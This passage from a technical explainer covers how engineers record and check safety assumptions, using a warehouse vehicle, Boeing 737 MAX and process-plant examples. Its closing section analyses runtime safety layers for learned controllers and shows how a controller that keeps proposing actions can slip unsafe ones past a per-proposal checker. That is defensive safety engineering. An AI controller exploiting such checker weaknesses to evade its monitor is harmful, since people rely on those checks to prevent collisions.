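| Alarm threshold | the reading at which somebody must act | one stop below 4 m/s²: inspect floor and tyres; two among the latest 1,000: re-validate the assumption |
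| Owner | a person with the authority to act | the site's maintenance manager, who can lower the speed limit |
| Review events | changes that force a review even without an alarm | new tyres or brakes, a new floor coating or cleaning product, a roof leak, a higher load limit, a move to another site |

The statement covers only full braking because ordinary stops are gentler. If the log mixed the two, most stops would seem to violate the assumption. The statement also limits the load because the vehicle slows at only 2.5 m/s² with 500 kg on board. Heavy loads at low speed therefore need a separate entry.

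A single slow stop would disprove the earlier assumption of "at least 4 m/s²". A rate allows for rare exceptions but weakens the guarantee. In up to 1 of 10,000 full-brake stops, the proof no longer applies and the vehicle depends on its margin. A rate can also hide a local danger. If 1 in 20,000 stops happens on a permanently wet patch, the statement can be true even though the vehicle brakes too slowly every time it stops there. The log should therefore include the location of each stop.

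Weak braking and slow reactions use up the same margin. With a reaction time of 0.35 s, the margin covers decelerations only down to 3.6 m/s², so the entries for braking and reaction time need to refer to each other.

The choice of sensor matters because a vehicle can keep sliding after its wheels lock. On a wet floor, wheel-speed readings could therefore make poor braking look excellent.

The alarm threshold follows from the stated rate. If exactly 1 in 10,000 stops is slow, about 10% of 1,000-stop blocks will contain at least one slow stop, so a single slow stop justifies an inspection but little more. Only about 0.5% of blocks will contain two or more. The team could add an earlier warning at 4.2 m/s², the lowest value from the commissioning tests.

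### Assumptions in a safety case

Engineers have several ways of recording assumptions, but none covers all nine fields. Many draw a safety case as a tree in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top node contains the main claim, the nodes below it split it into smaller claims, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report. Assumption and context nodes sit beside the claims they qualify. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) allows a context node to contain a statement, such as the name of a contractor, or a reference to a document, such as the system design description.

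Recording assumptions next to the claims that depend on them would have helped the Ariane reviewers, because anyone who reads a claim also sees its assumptions. But if a node only cites a long design document, readers can miss an assumption as easily as they could in the Ariane paperwork.

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a related standard from the software consortium OMG, defines an assumption as a claim that its author intentionally declares without evidence or argument. Under this definition, the braking statement is an ordinary claim because 400 tests support it. The assumption is that the floor will stay as it was during those tests. This assumption is the part most likely to become false, but an author can add it to the tree without saying what to measure, when to raise an alarm or who is responsible.

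### Assumptions of use

Suppliers often design a component without knowing which machine it will go into. The car industry calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier designs it for assumed conditions and lists them as assumptions of use. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a safety manual for automotive chips, makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of these assumptions.

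The Ariane Board wanted a similar declaration for every mission-critical device. A line stating the highest horizontal velocity that the alignment program could handle would have let the Ariane 5 team compare that limit with the velocities on the new trajectory.

The list passes from supplier to customer, and the customer checks it when building the machine. This does not by itself require anyone to check the list again after the floor or the load has changed, or to tell the supplier when an assumption fails in use. Dividing safety work among companies has long been difficult. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) analysed the problems of applying this approach in a supply chain that runs from car makers to chip suppliers.

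### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component will do, provided that its surroundings meet certain conditions. The warehouse vehicle could have three:

- **Brakes:** if the total mass is at most 500 kg and the floor's friction coefficient is at least 0.41, the vehicle slows at 4 m/s² or more.
- **Computer:** if the processor load stays below 80%, the brake command follows within 0.3 s.
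- **Braking layer:** if the vehicle slows at 4 m/s² or more, reacts within 0.3 s, travels at no more than 3 m/s and receives correct distance readings, it stops before a stationary obstacle.

Engineers can combine the contracts by using one component's guarantee to satisfy another's assumption. The brakes' and computer's guarantees satisfy two of the layer's four assumptions. The combined contract then assumes only correct distance readings and the limits on mass, friction, processor load and speed. A supplier can replace the brakes without a new analysis of the whole vehicle if the new ones meet the same guarantees under the same assumptions.

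This makes contracts the most precise of the established methods, and software can check whether they fit together. However, some assumptions are about the environment, such as the friction of the floor, and no component guarantees them. Li and colleagues object that assume-guarantee frameworks treat assumptions as statements to be proved formally, when many describe a world that has no formal definition. A contract for the Ariane unit would have exposed the error only if somebody had also written down the trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out.

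### IEEE 2846 and the behaviour of other road users

The guarantee for the warehouse vehicle covers only stationary obstacles. Automated cars also need assumptions about how other people move, and IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, lists the minimum set. The list covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

In slides from shortly before publication, IEEE (2022) showed how the working group built the list. For each common driving situation and type of road user, the group identified the properties of motion that matter and set a bound on each. For example, a car following another vehicle may assume that the one ahead brakes no harder than some maximum, β(t) ≤ β_max. The slides give no number for β_max, but they cite a German regulation under which an automated vehicle may assume that vehicles in front slow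 at no more than 10 m/s².

The missing numbers strongly affect how early the layer must brake. Suppose the warehouse team wants the vehicle to stop before it meets a person coming straight towards it. The vehicle takes 1.05 s and 2.03 m to stop. The maximum pedestrian speeds that the working group collected from earlier research include 1.8 m/s for walking, 4.0 m/s for jogging and 12.4 m/s for running jaywalkers. At these speeds, the layer would have to start braking when the person is 3.9 m, 6.2 m or 15 m away, respectively. *IEEE 3321-2024*, a later companion document, offers guidance on finding values. Recorded traffic is another source, and *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) developed a way to derive foreseeable manoeuvres from it.

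The standard has other deliberate gaps. The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, puts errors in perception and prediction out of scope and warns that the standard does not guarantee overall system safety. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves open how a vehicle's ODD should affect the assumptions. A bound on pedestrian speed might reasonably differ between a motorway and a school street. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard sets no procedure for assessing conformity, and that two vehicles that both conform may still be unsafe when they meet.

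### Which assumptions researchers write down

To find out which assumptions researchers record in practice, Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. They looked for the word "assume" and phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to". For each assumption they noted a short statement, a formal version, the guarantees that depend on it and the stated consequence if it is false. These match several fields of the register entry. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags and grouped the tags into four categories.

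The 423 assumptions received 637 tags, because one assumption can have several. Modelling assumptions, such as the claim that a set of equations describes the machine well enough, accounted for 53.8% of the tags, and sensing and perception accounted for 8.5%. Perception assumptions were also less common behind safety guarantees than behind claims about feasibility or performance, although missing an obstacle can obviously cause a collision.

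One paper in the survey gives a complete sensing assumption, that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, and its safety proof holds only under that condition. The warehouse vehicle could use a similar rule. If its distance sensor reports every 50 ms, one lost reading can delay braking by 15 cm of travel, which the margin covers, but two in a row can delay it by 30 cm, which exceeds the margin. The register should therefore state that no two consecutive readings go missing.

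Authors rarely stated explicit assumptions about neural networks, even when they used one. Most treated the network as a generic mathematical function, for example a smooth one. When a guarantee based on this treatment fails, readers cannot tell from the paper whether the network's properties were responsible.

Li and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. State whether the guarantee depends on where the system starts, and test how sensitive it is to that starting region. The braking guarantee does depend on it, since nothing can save the vehicle if a box falls from a shelf one metre ahead.
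2. State the conditions on sensing and perception, such as noise, delay, lost readings and minimum detection rates, and show what happens when they get worse.
3. Report measurable properties of the neural network, such as a limit on how much its output can change when its input changes slightly, its calibration error, or the conditions it can handle.
4. Report uncertainty in a fixed format that separates the risk in operation from the risk that the collected data were misleading.

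For the last of these they suggest the form

Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the process of collecting data, Ω is the operation of the machine, α is the accepted failure rate and δ is the accepted chance that the data led to a false conclusion.

The braking entry gives an α of 1 in 10,000 but no δ. If the team accepts a δ of 5% and relies on counting alone, it needs 29,956 independent full-brake stops without a slow one, because 0.9999 to that power is just below 0.05. At the same δ, the 400 commissioning stops support only a rate of about 1 in 134. The 1 in 10,000 claim therefore depends on the shape of the distribution. If decelerations follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a value below 4 is five standard deviations away and almost never occurs. But 400 stops cannot confirm that the bell curve holds that far from the mean, so the entry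 should record it as an assumption too.

The survey covers only papers, so it may miss sensor records that engineering teams keep internally and assumptions that authors cut to stay within a page limit. Its selection favoured work with explicit guarantees, so it probably includes too much work on modelling and too little on perception and deployment. Li and colleagues also assigned the tags by hand, and they warn that their broad "system abstraction" tag may have absorbed assumptions about sensors and networks. The low share for sensing is a reason to check a register for missing entries, but it can't be used to estimate how many industry has missed.

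### Linking a dataset to the envelope

Earlier interviews suggest that industry has similar trouble. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries, and identified 17 challenges. Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for how varied or complete the training data should be. One recalled an instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what it meant. Others chose data by undocumented habits, or could not inspect a model because its supplier would not disclose the details. The study is small, and contacts at the companies proposed the interviewees. It still shows why the evidence field is harder to fill in for a learned component. The evidence is often a dataset, and somebody has to show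 which operating conditions it supports.

*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026), a doctoral proposal, would explicitly link an operational design domain (ODD) to the recordings that cover it. Engineers would describe the ODD in plain language, break it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and turn these into a list of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's possible motion, the motion of others and the surroundings. They would then map every scenario to the recordings that show it, so they could look up the evidence for a given condition or find the conditions a given recording supports. They could also collect more data for scenarios with too few recordings and remove recordings that match no scenario. The abstract claims that this shrinks datasets substantially while preserving performance, but Rabe lists the experiments that would test the claim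 as future work.

Coverage measures can express how good the link is. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two from earlier research on automated driving. The first measures how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and a low value means that evidence is missing. The second measures how much of the recorded driving fits the scenario catalogue, and a low value suggests that the written envelope omits something the vehicle meets in use.

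*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes an order for checking a dataset, applying objectives from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to simulated near-collisions between aircraft. Engineers first check whether the data reflect the distribution of conditions in the ODD, and add data where they find gaps. They then check whether the dataset covers all relevant combinations of parameters. This check comes second because each addition changes the mix of data and would make an earlier result out of date. The evidence field in a register should therefore name the exact version of the dataset.

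Teams also need to record the conditions at the time of measurement. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), a study of how to design datasets for urban driving, found that some elements of an ODD are hard to recover from existing recordings. Outside services can fill some gaps, but their information may be less accurate than the dataset's own. The warehouse team should therefore note on the day of the brake tests whether the floor was wet, because a log of speeds and distances does not show it.

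## How are recorded assumptions checked against field data?

Engineers assumed that the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries would fail dangerously once in 10 million flight hours. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, reports that two failed in the first 52,000 flight hours. At the assumed rate, the expected number of failures by then was about 0.005, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. Leveson and Thomas (2018) add that the battery failure cut power to valves that should have directed smoke out of the aircraft.

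Many false assumptions first show up in minor ways, such as a stop that is slower than assumed but still ends short of the obstacle. Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, proposes searching systematically for leading indicators, which she defines as warnings that an assumption has failed or become fragile. She derives them from the assumptions behind the particular system. Companies have collected general indicators, such as the maintenance backlog, for decades, but she thinks this has achieved little. NASA's Space Shuttle programme gathered 600 metrics a month just before the loss of Columbia, and none of them helped to predict it.

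### Planning for an assumption to fail

Leveson borrows part of her vocabulary from assumption-based planning, which the RAND research institute developed mainly for the US Army.

| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping action | a measure that keeps the assumption true | absorbent mats at the dock door; a rule that the site buys only tyres it has tested |
| Hedging action | a preparation for the day the assumption fails | a way to cut every vehicle's speed limit to 2 m/s at once |
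| Signpost | a foreseeable change with a planned response | a new floor coating, after which the team repeats the brake tests |
| Assumption checking | a check during operation that the assumption still holds | a regular review of the logged decelerations |

The speed cut would work on the wet floor. At a speed of 2 m/s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 1.6 m to stop, well within the 2.3 m at which the layer brakes.

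Signposts only catch changes that somebody foresaw. A new floor coating needs a purchase order, so the team can arrange for the order to trigger a brake test. A roof leak has no purchase order to trigger a test, so the team has to discover it by checking.

Leveson's main example is TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers required it to handle aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed airliners fly at up to 600 knots. The arrival of faster aircraft would be a signpost. The designers also assumed traffic would reach at most 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile over 20 years, which somebody has to check by counting aircraft.

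Other assumptions behind TCAS concerned people. Two air traffic controllers were supposed to be on duty when two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, but only one was working. The airline involved was also supposed to train its pilots to follow TCAS whenever its instructions conflicted with the controller's. Both assumptions had been false for some time before the accident. Apparently, either nobody was responsible for checking the training or the checks were not done. Leveson argues that the failure of either assumption could have served as a leading indicator.

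Leveson wants each indicator to have a record, much like a register entry, that includes the response to a failure. Teams should agree on that response in advance, because people under pressure tend to explain away a bad reading. She suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring, since project managers also have schedules and budgets to protect.

### Possible or probable?

Leveson asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She calls this vulnerability and prefers it to estimating how likely failure is. If the assumption could plausibly fail, engineers should protect against the failure or watch for it.

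Part of her argument is that the estimates are poor. A new design has no operating history, and many software errors and management decisions do not follow a probability distribution. Groups that assessed the same system have calculated very different accident frequencies. People also judge an event unlikely when they cannot easily imagine how it would happen. After accidents, investigators often find that engineers had identified the hazard early and dismissed it as too improbable. The dismissal tends to last because nobody then analyses how the hazard could arise or how cheaply a small design change would remove it.

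She concedes that plausibility partly stands in for likelihood. For example, she treats a meteorite strike on an aircraft as practically impossible because none has ever happened and nothing has made one more likely. She defends this approach by arguing that people make fewer mistakes when they choose between "possible" and "impossible" than when they have to justify a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million.

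Almost every assumption in a register could fail within ten years, and no team can watch them all closely. An early version of Leveson's approach found 250 risks in one part of NASA's management structure. EWaSAP, a related method that derives warning signs from a hazard analysis, produced 43 signs for a drinking-water plant, and the plant's staff adopted 14 of them. Leveson accepts that teams must choose, and would rank indicators by the severity of the hazards they relate to. She expects shaping and hedging actions to remove the need for continual checks on most assumptions.

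Ranking assumptions by severity leaves many ties. A wet floor and badly fitted brake pads can cause the same collision, but the floor can change within an hour, while a mechanic may touch the brakes only twice a year. A sensible team would check the floor daily and the brakes after each service, which relies on a judgement about likelihood. Leveson's question works best for deciding which assumptions go into the register. To decide how often to check each one, the team needs a rough estimate of how often it fails, which field data gradually provide.

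### Measurements tied to a claim

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, builds checks against field data into the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold that engineers tie to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer supported, even if nobody has been hurt.

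A safety performance indicator (SPI) for braking could be the share of full-brake stops with deceleration below 4 m/s², with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, tied to the claim that the vehicle stops before a stationary obstacle. A second SPI could count brake commands that take longer than 0.3 s. An ordinary performance figure isn't tied to a specific claim, so if collisions per 1,000 km rise, the warehouse team knows something is wrong but not which part of the safety argument has failed.

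El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*, propose a similar scheme for Britain's roads. They object that Leveson's method does not specify a metric for every assumption or a way to monitor them continuously. Their scheme gives each assumption an indicator, a threshold and a corrective action. They separate assumptions that a sensor or log can measure from those that need an occasional audit. Tyre wear is measurable, but checking whether the night shift dries the floor after cleaning probably requires an audit.

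One alarm threshold is rarely enough to catch both large and small changes. The register already has an alarm for two slow stops among the latest 1,000. If a leak makes 1% of stops slow, that alarm will almost certainly go off within 1,000 stops. But if worn tyres raise the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500, a given block of 1,000 stops has only a 6% chance of including at least two slow ones, so the team needs a longer record to notice the change.

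### How process plants compare design with operation

The oil and gas industry has detailed methods for comparing recorded assumptions with field data for safety instrumented systems (SIS), the sensors, logic and valves that shut a plant down when something goes wrong. Vatn (2024), in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, explains that these comparisons are necessary because designers have to use generic reliability data, which may not match the new equipment. According to *Are your SIS Performance Assumptions Realistic?*, published by the consultancy exida, the standard IEC 61511 requires operators to compare actual with assumed performance periodically.

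A detailed guide from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF shows how. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, count dangerous undetected failures, which would prevent a component from doing its job and which come to light only in a test or a real emergency. If a plant has n similar components, each fails at the assumed rate λ, and the observation lasts for a time t, the expected number of failures is

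E = n·t·λ.

If a plant has 500 smoke detectors, each with an assumed rate of one failure per million hours, its engineers should expect about four failures a year. If they find more, they should look for the cause and consider testing more often. If they find fewer, they may consider testing less often.

An expected number is an average, so exceeding it once is weak evidence. Even if the assumed rate is right, plant staff will find five or more failed detectors in about 45% of years. Finding that many is a reasonable trigger for examining the failed detectors, but not for concluding that the design figure was wrong.

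When a plant has little data of its own, Hauge and Lundteigen combine the design estimate with operating experience. Engineers state the design rate λ and a more pessimistic rate λ_c, which is usually twice as high. They then calculate

α = λ/(λ_c − λ)² and γ = α·λ,

and after x failures in a total operating time T, the updated rate is

(γ + x)/(α + T).

The formula treats the design estimate as if it were earlier experience, with γ failures in α hours. In the example, 35 valves have a design rate of 2.9 failures per million hours, which counts as one failure in roughly 350,000 hours. Over three years, or about 920,000 valve-hours, the valves have one failure in total. Adding the two gives 2 failures in 1.27 million hours, an updated rate of 1.6 per million hours, compared with 1.1 from the plant's data alone.

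A design estimate with low stated uncertainty can outweigh the field data. If λ is one failure in 100 million hours and λ_c is twice that, the design estimate carries as much weight as more than 10,000 years of operation. Hauge and Lundteigen therefore set a minimum for λ_c of 5 failures in 10 million hours. They stop using the design estimate once the plant's data are about as certain as the design figure, which usually takes at least two failures. SINTEF has since revised the guideline, so operators should take the current procedure from the latest version, *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023).

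Plants also need to compare the actual demand rate with the rate assumed in the design. Hauge and Lundteigen list the demand rate among the assumptions that safety analyses should state clearly. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* argues that process plants cannot validate it before operation. If real demands exceed the assumed number, hazardous events can occur at nearly ten times the tolerable rate even though the safety function meets its design criteria. For example, if one full stop in 10,000 is slow, a warehouse fleet that brakes fully 1,000 times a year averages one slow stop every ten years. At 10,000 full stops a year, it averages one every year with no change to the brakes or floor. The demand rate matters particularly with a learned controller, because retraining can change it.

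### What the braking log can prove

Suppose 20 vehicles each make five full-brake stops a day. After 30 days, the log contains 3,000 stops, all at 4 m/s² or more.

If 1 in 1,000 stops were slow, the chance of seeing no slow stops in 3,000 would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Confirming the register's figure of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence requires about 30,000 stops with no slow ones, which would take the fleet 300 days and a single vehicle more than 16 years.

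The process-plant formula appears to give a quicker answer, but most of its result comes from the assumption that the team wanted to test. With a design rate of 1 slow stop in 10,000 and a pessimistic rate of twice that, the formula treats the design estimate as if the team had already observed one slow stop in 10,000. After 3,000 clean stops, the updated rate is 1 in 13,000, which seems to satisfy the register. This figure is useful as a best estimate, but the safety case should not cite it as independent confirmation.

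Requiring 30,000 clean stops can also fail good vehicles. If the true rate of slow stops is exactly 1 in 10,000, the fleet has only a 5% chance of passing, and even at 1 in 100,000 the chance is only 74%. The team can allow for this by deciding in advance to continue the count after a slow stop. With one slow stop, it needs about 47,400 stops in total to support the same claim.

Field data can refute an assumption much faster. Suppose the log shows eight slow stops in 20,000, where the register leads the team to expect at most two. If slow stops occur independently at the assumed rate, the probability of eight or more is

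1 − Σ e⁻² · 2ᵏ/k! (k from 0 to 7) ≈ 0.0011,

or about once in 900 times. The team should conclude that the assumption is probably false.

It can also estimate how far off the assumption is. The observed rate is 1 in 2,500. Hauge and Lundteigen calculate a 90% confidence interval for x failures from the chi-square distribution, a standard statistical table:

lower limit = χ²(5%, 2x)/(2T), upper limit = χ²(95%, 2x + 2)/(2T).

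The percentage is the share of the distribution that lies below the table value, and the second number in brackets is the row of the table. For eight slow stops in T = 20,000, the table values are 7.96 and 28.87, so the true rate probably lies between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,400. Hauge and Lundteigen require a plant to test twice as often when the observed rate is more than double the design rate and the whole interval lies above the design rate. The braking log meets both conditions.

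The team should look at the logged decelerations as well as the count, because the count does not show how hard each vehicle braked. If all eight vehicles slowed at 3.9 m/s², the margin easily covered them, and the team has time to find the cause. But a single stop at 2 m/s² would have ended in a collision at 1.8 m/s.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. Checking 30 recorded assumptions every month means 360 checks a year. If each check has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, the team will investigate 18 false alarms a year on average and may stop taking alarms seriously. If the chance is 1 in 900, the team will get one false alarm every two and a half years on average, but the checks will miss smaller changes.

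### Why the log can look too good

The calculations assume that the logged stops are a fair sample of the conditions that the guarantee covers. A safety layer can make the sample unrepresentative. Suppose the team replaces the braking layer with the gentler filter from the first section (γ = 1 per second). From 3 m/s, this filter never commands more than about 1.8 m/s² of braking. The vehicle can brake that hard on both the dry and the wet floor, so the log looks the same on both. Thousands of safe stops would provide no evidence that the brakes can deliver 4 m/s².

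People can also keep an assumption from being tested in the field. If staff fence off wet patches, the vehicles never brake there, and the log shows only that the fence works. If somebody forgets the fence one night, the team has no data on what will happen. Deliberate tests can fill this gap, provided that the team makes full-brake stops in the worst places as well as on a clean test strip. Process plants have long relied on functional tests, such as checking a gas detector without starting a real leak, but Hauge and Lundteigen warn that a test may never fully represent a real emergency.

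Field data also contain few examples of rare conditions. If the floor is wet for 1% of stops, 3,000 stops include only about 30 on a wet floor. If none of those 30 is slow, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 10 wet stops are slow. The team should calculate a separate upper limit on the rate of slow stops for each important condition, since dry stops provide no information about wet ones.

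The same applies to differences between vehicles. If one of the 20 vehicles has worn tyres and brakes too slowly in 1 of 500 stops, and the other 19 never do, the fleet as a whole still meets the 1 in 10,000 limit.

Recording rules can exclude the most useful events. Suppose the vehicles have little storage and save data only when they stop within 10 cm of an obstacle. A vehicle that slows at 3.5 m/s² violates the assumption but stops 11 cm from the obstacle, so the violation isn't recorded. The recorder misses every slow stop between about 3.46 and 4 m/s². The team also needs the total number of full-brake stops to calculate the rate of slow ones.

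Alarm thresholds can drift as well. Leveson describes how the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, switched off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, probably to save money. The plant raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed an early warning before the 1984 disaster. Staff do not report every error, so Leveson wants regular audits in addition to incident reports.

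Stops are also not independent. Eight slow stops on the same wet patch in one afternoon call for immediate action, but they provide much less evidence about the long-term rate than eight in different months. If slow stops always came in groups of four, the team would expect half a group in 20,000 stops, and the eight slow stops would count as two groups. The chance of two or more groups is about 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 900 for eight or more independent slow stops.

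Clean records have the same weakness. With groups of four, the team would need about 120,000 clean stops instead of 30,000 to support the claim. If all of them took place during a dry summer, they would provide little evidence about winter. Counting days, locations and seasons separately shows more accurately how much the team has observed.

### Pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

Some of the most important assumptions concern what people will do when automation fails. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined such assumptions after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed all 157. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) drew on the preliminary accident reports.

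Boeing had added an automatic function called MCAS to the aircraft because the larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. In both accidents the sensor reading was wrong.

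Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It made four assumptions about the pilots' response:

- they would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure;
- they would need no exceptional skill or strength;
- they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls;
- they would follow the procedures they had memorised in training.

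These assumptions were consistent with US regulations and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. They supported its decision to classify the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In the real aircraft, that fault also shook the control column to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator had to recognise one problem without these distractions. When Boeing revised MCAS in 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard in the simulator again, and its classification stayed the same.

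The flight before the Lion Air crash provided field data on Boeing's assumption that crews would respond immediately. A different crew was flying the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. They countered several automatic nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim system that moves the stabiliser. He switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he switched it off again. The crew landed safely, but they had not responded as quickly as Boeing had assumed. Afterwards the captain told an engineer about the airspeed, altitude and control-feel warnings. The NTSB's account of that conversation does not mention the nose-down movements, the only detail directly relevant to Boeing's assumption.

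On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. In November 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered an expanded procedure for this failure, which required pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. On the Ethiopian flight, the recorded data suggest that the crew switched off the electric trim but that it was on again shortly before the crash.

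The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and never matched the assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. In a separate statement, the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions in its report and had left that analysis to the investigators in charge.

The report made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary. Manufacturers of other large aircraft should do the same, and the FAA should inform foreign regulators. The FAA should also develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. Finally, it should develop design standards for cockpit tools that show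 pilots which action matters most, and then require aircraft to have them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

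## What changes when the controller is a learned model?

A learned controller's data range is the set of inputs it handles well, most of which resemble its training data. The safety layer's guarantee holds in a different range, called its operating envelope. Engineers sometimes describe both ranges as the conditions the system was "designed for", which makes them easy to confuse.

The warehouse vehicle's network uses camera images, so lighting and packaging help define its data range. The braking layer does not use those images, so the vehicle can leave the network's data range while staying within the braking layer's operating range, or the reverse.

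### Four combinations

With familiar pallets on a dry floor, the vehicle is inside both ranges. The network steers around obstacles and the layer seldom acts.

Then a supplier starts wrapping its pallets in silver film. The network's training data included no such pallets. It wrongly classifies the reflections as open floor and drives the vehicle towards a pallet at 3 m/s. The safety layer measures the distance with its own laser scanner, brakes at 2.3 m and stops the vehicle 27 cm short. Every assumption behind the layer still holds, even though the network's input is outside its data range.

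That is true only because the scanner detects the packaging. Clear film might let the laser beam through, and the scanner might miss a low parcel. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), one laser-based detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.05 and b is 5 cm. At 2.3 m, the detector is certain to find anything at least 16.5 cm high. It is certain to find a parcel 10 cm high only within 1 m, and the vehicle can stop in that distance only if it travels at no more than about 1.87 m/s. The minimum obstacle height therefore belongs in the assumption register.

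When the pallets are familiar but the floor is wet, the network drives as usual because the camera images look normal. The safety layer then brakes too late, as in the collision described earlier, and a detector for unusual images would not raise an alarm.

Silver pallets on a wet floor take the vehicle outside both ranges. The layer has to act often but cannot stop the vehicle in time.

The remedies differ too. Retraining the network on silver pallets does not change the braking distance, and designing the layer for 2 m/s² protects the vehicle on the wet floor but does not help the network recognise a pallet.

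### Is the guarantee independent of the controller?

Safety layers are appealing largely because their guarantees should hold for any controller. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers do not need to repeat the verification when the controller changes, which would help greatly if a team retrains its network every month. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

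Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when the claim is true. Their paper is a draft, with proofs but no experiments. It begins with a common design for which the claim fails. A learned controller proposes several actions, a checker tests each one separately, and the machine executes the first that passes. Suppose the checker wrongly passes an unsafe action with probability α = 0.05. If all k proposals are unsafe and the checker's errors are independent, the probability that an unsafe action gets through is

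1 − (1 − α)ᵏ,

which is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. The controller does not have to be hostile. It only has to keep trying.

These figures depend on how the checker's errors are related across proposals. If it makes the same error on every proposal, the probability stays at 0.05. If its errors never coincide, the probability is kα, which reaches 0.5 after 10 proposals and 1 after 20. A team that allows 50 proposals and doesn't know how the errors are related would need an α of 0.001 to keep the overall risk no higher than 0.05.

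The remedy is to check the whole set of permitted actions at once. An action counts as safe here if it breaks no safety rule and leaves the fallback able to prevent harm. The layer computes a set of permitted actions, and it makes an error if the set contains even one unsafe action. However often the controller tries, it can then do no worse than pick the worst action in the set. Wan and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for every controller under these conditions:

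- At each decision t, the probability that the permitted set contains an unsafe action is at most ᾱₜ, whatever the controller has done so far.
- The controller has no other route to the motors and brakes, and any proposal outside the set triggers the fallback.
- Before release, engineers have shown that safe actions and the fallback together prevent harm, except with a probability of at most η that holds for every possible controller.

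There is also a technical condition on the sets, which is always met when the controller chooses from a finite list of actions. The probability of harm over T decisions is then at most

ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η.

This bound holds even if somebody replaces the controller mid-trip, or the controller is hostile and knows the true state of the world.

The sum can grow quickly. A layer that decides 20 times a second makes 576,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift. To keep the sum below 1 in 1,000, the limit for each decision must be about 1 in 576 million. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend confining the statistical uncertainty to the estimate of the machine's state. The layer maintains a range of states that contains the true one throughout the shift with probability at least 1 − Γ. It then uses a fixed calculation to permit only actions safe for every state in the range. The bound becomes Γ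 + η, without a sum over decisions.

A team can easily break the second condition by accident. For example, if the layer skips its check whenever the network reports very high confidence, a wrong output can go unchecked. However, letting the network's suggestions shrink the permitted set is harmless.

The theorem covers a single layer between the controller and the machine. Several layers on separate channels would require redoing the calculation.

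### What the layer cannot observe

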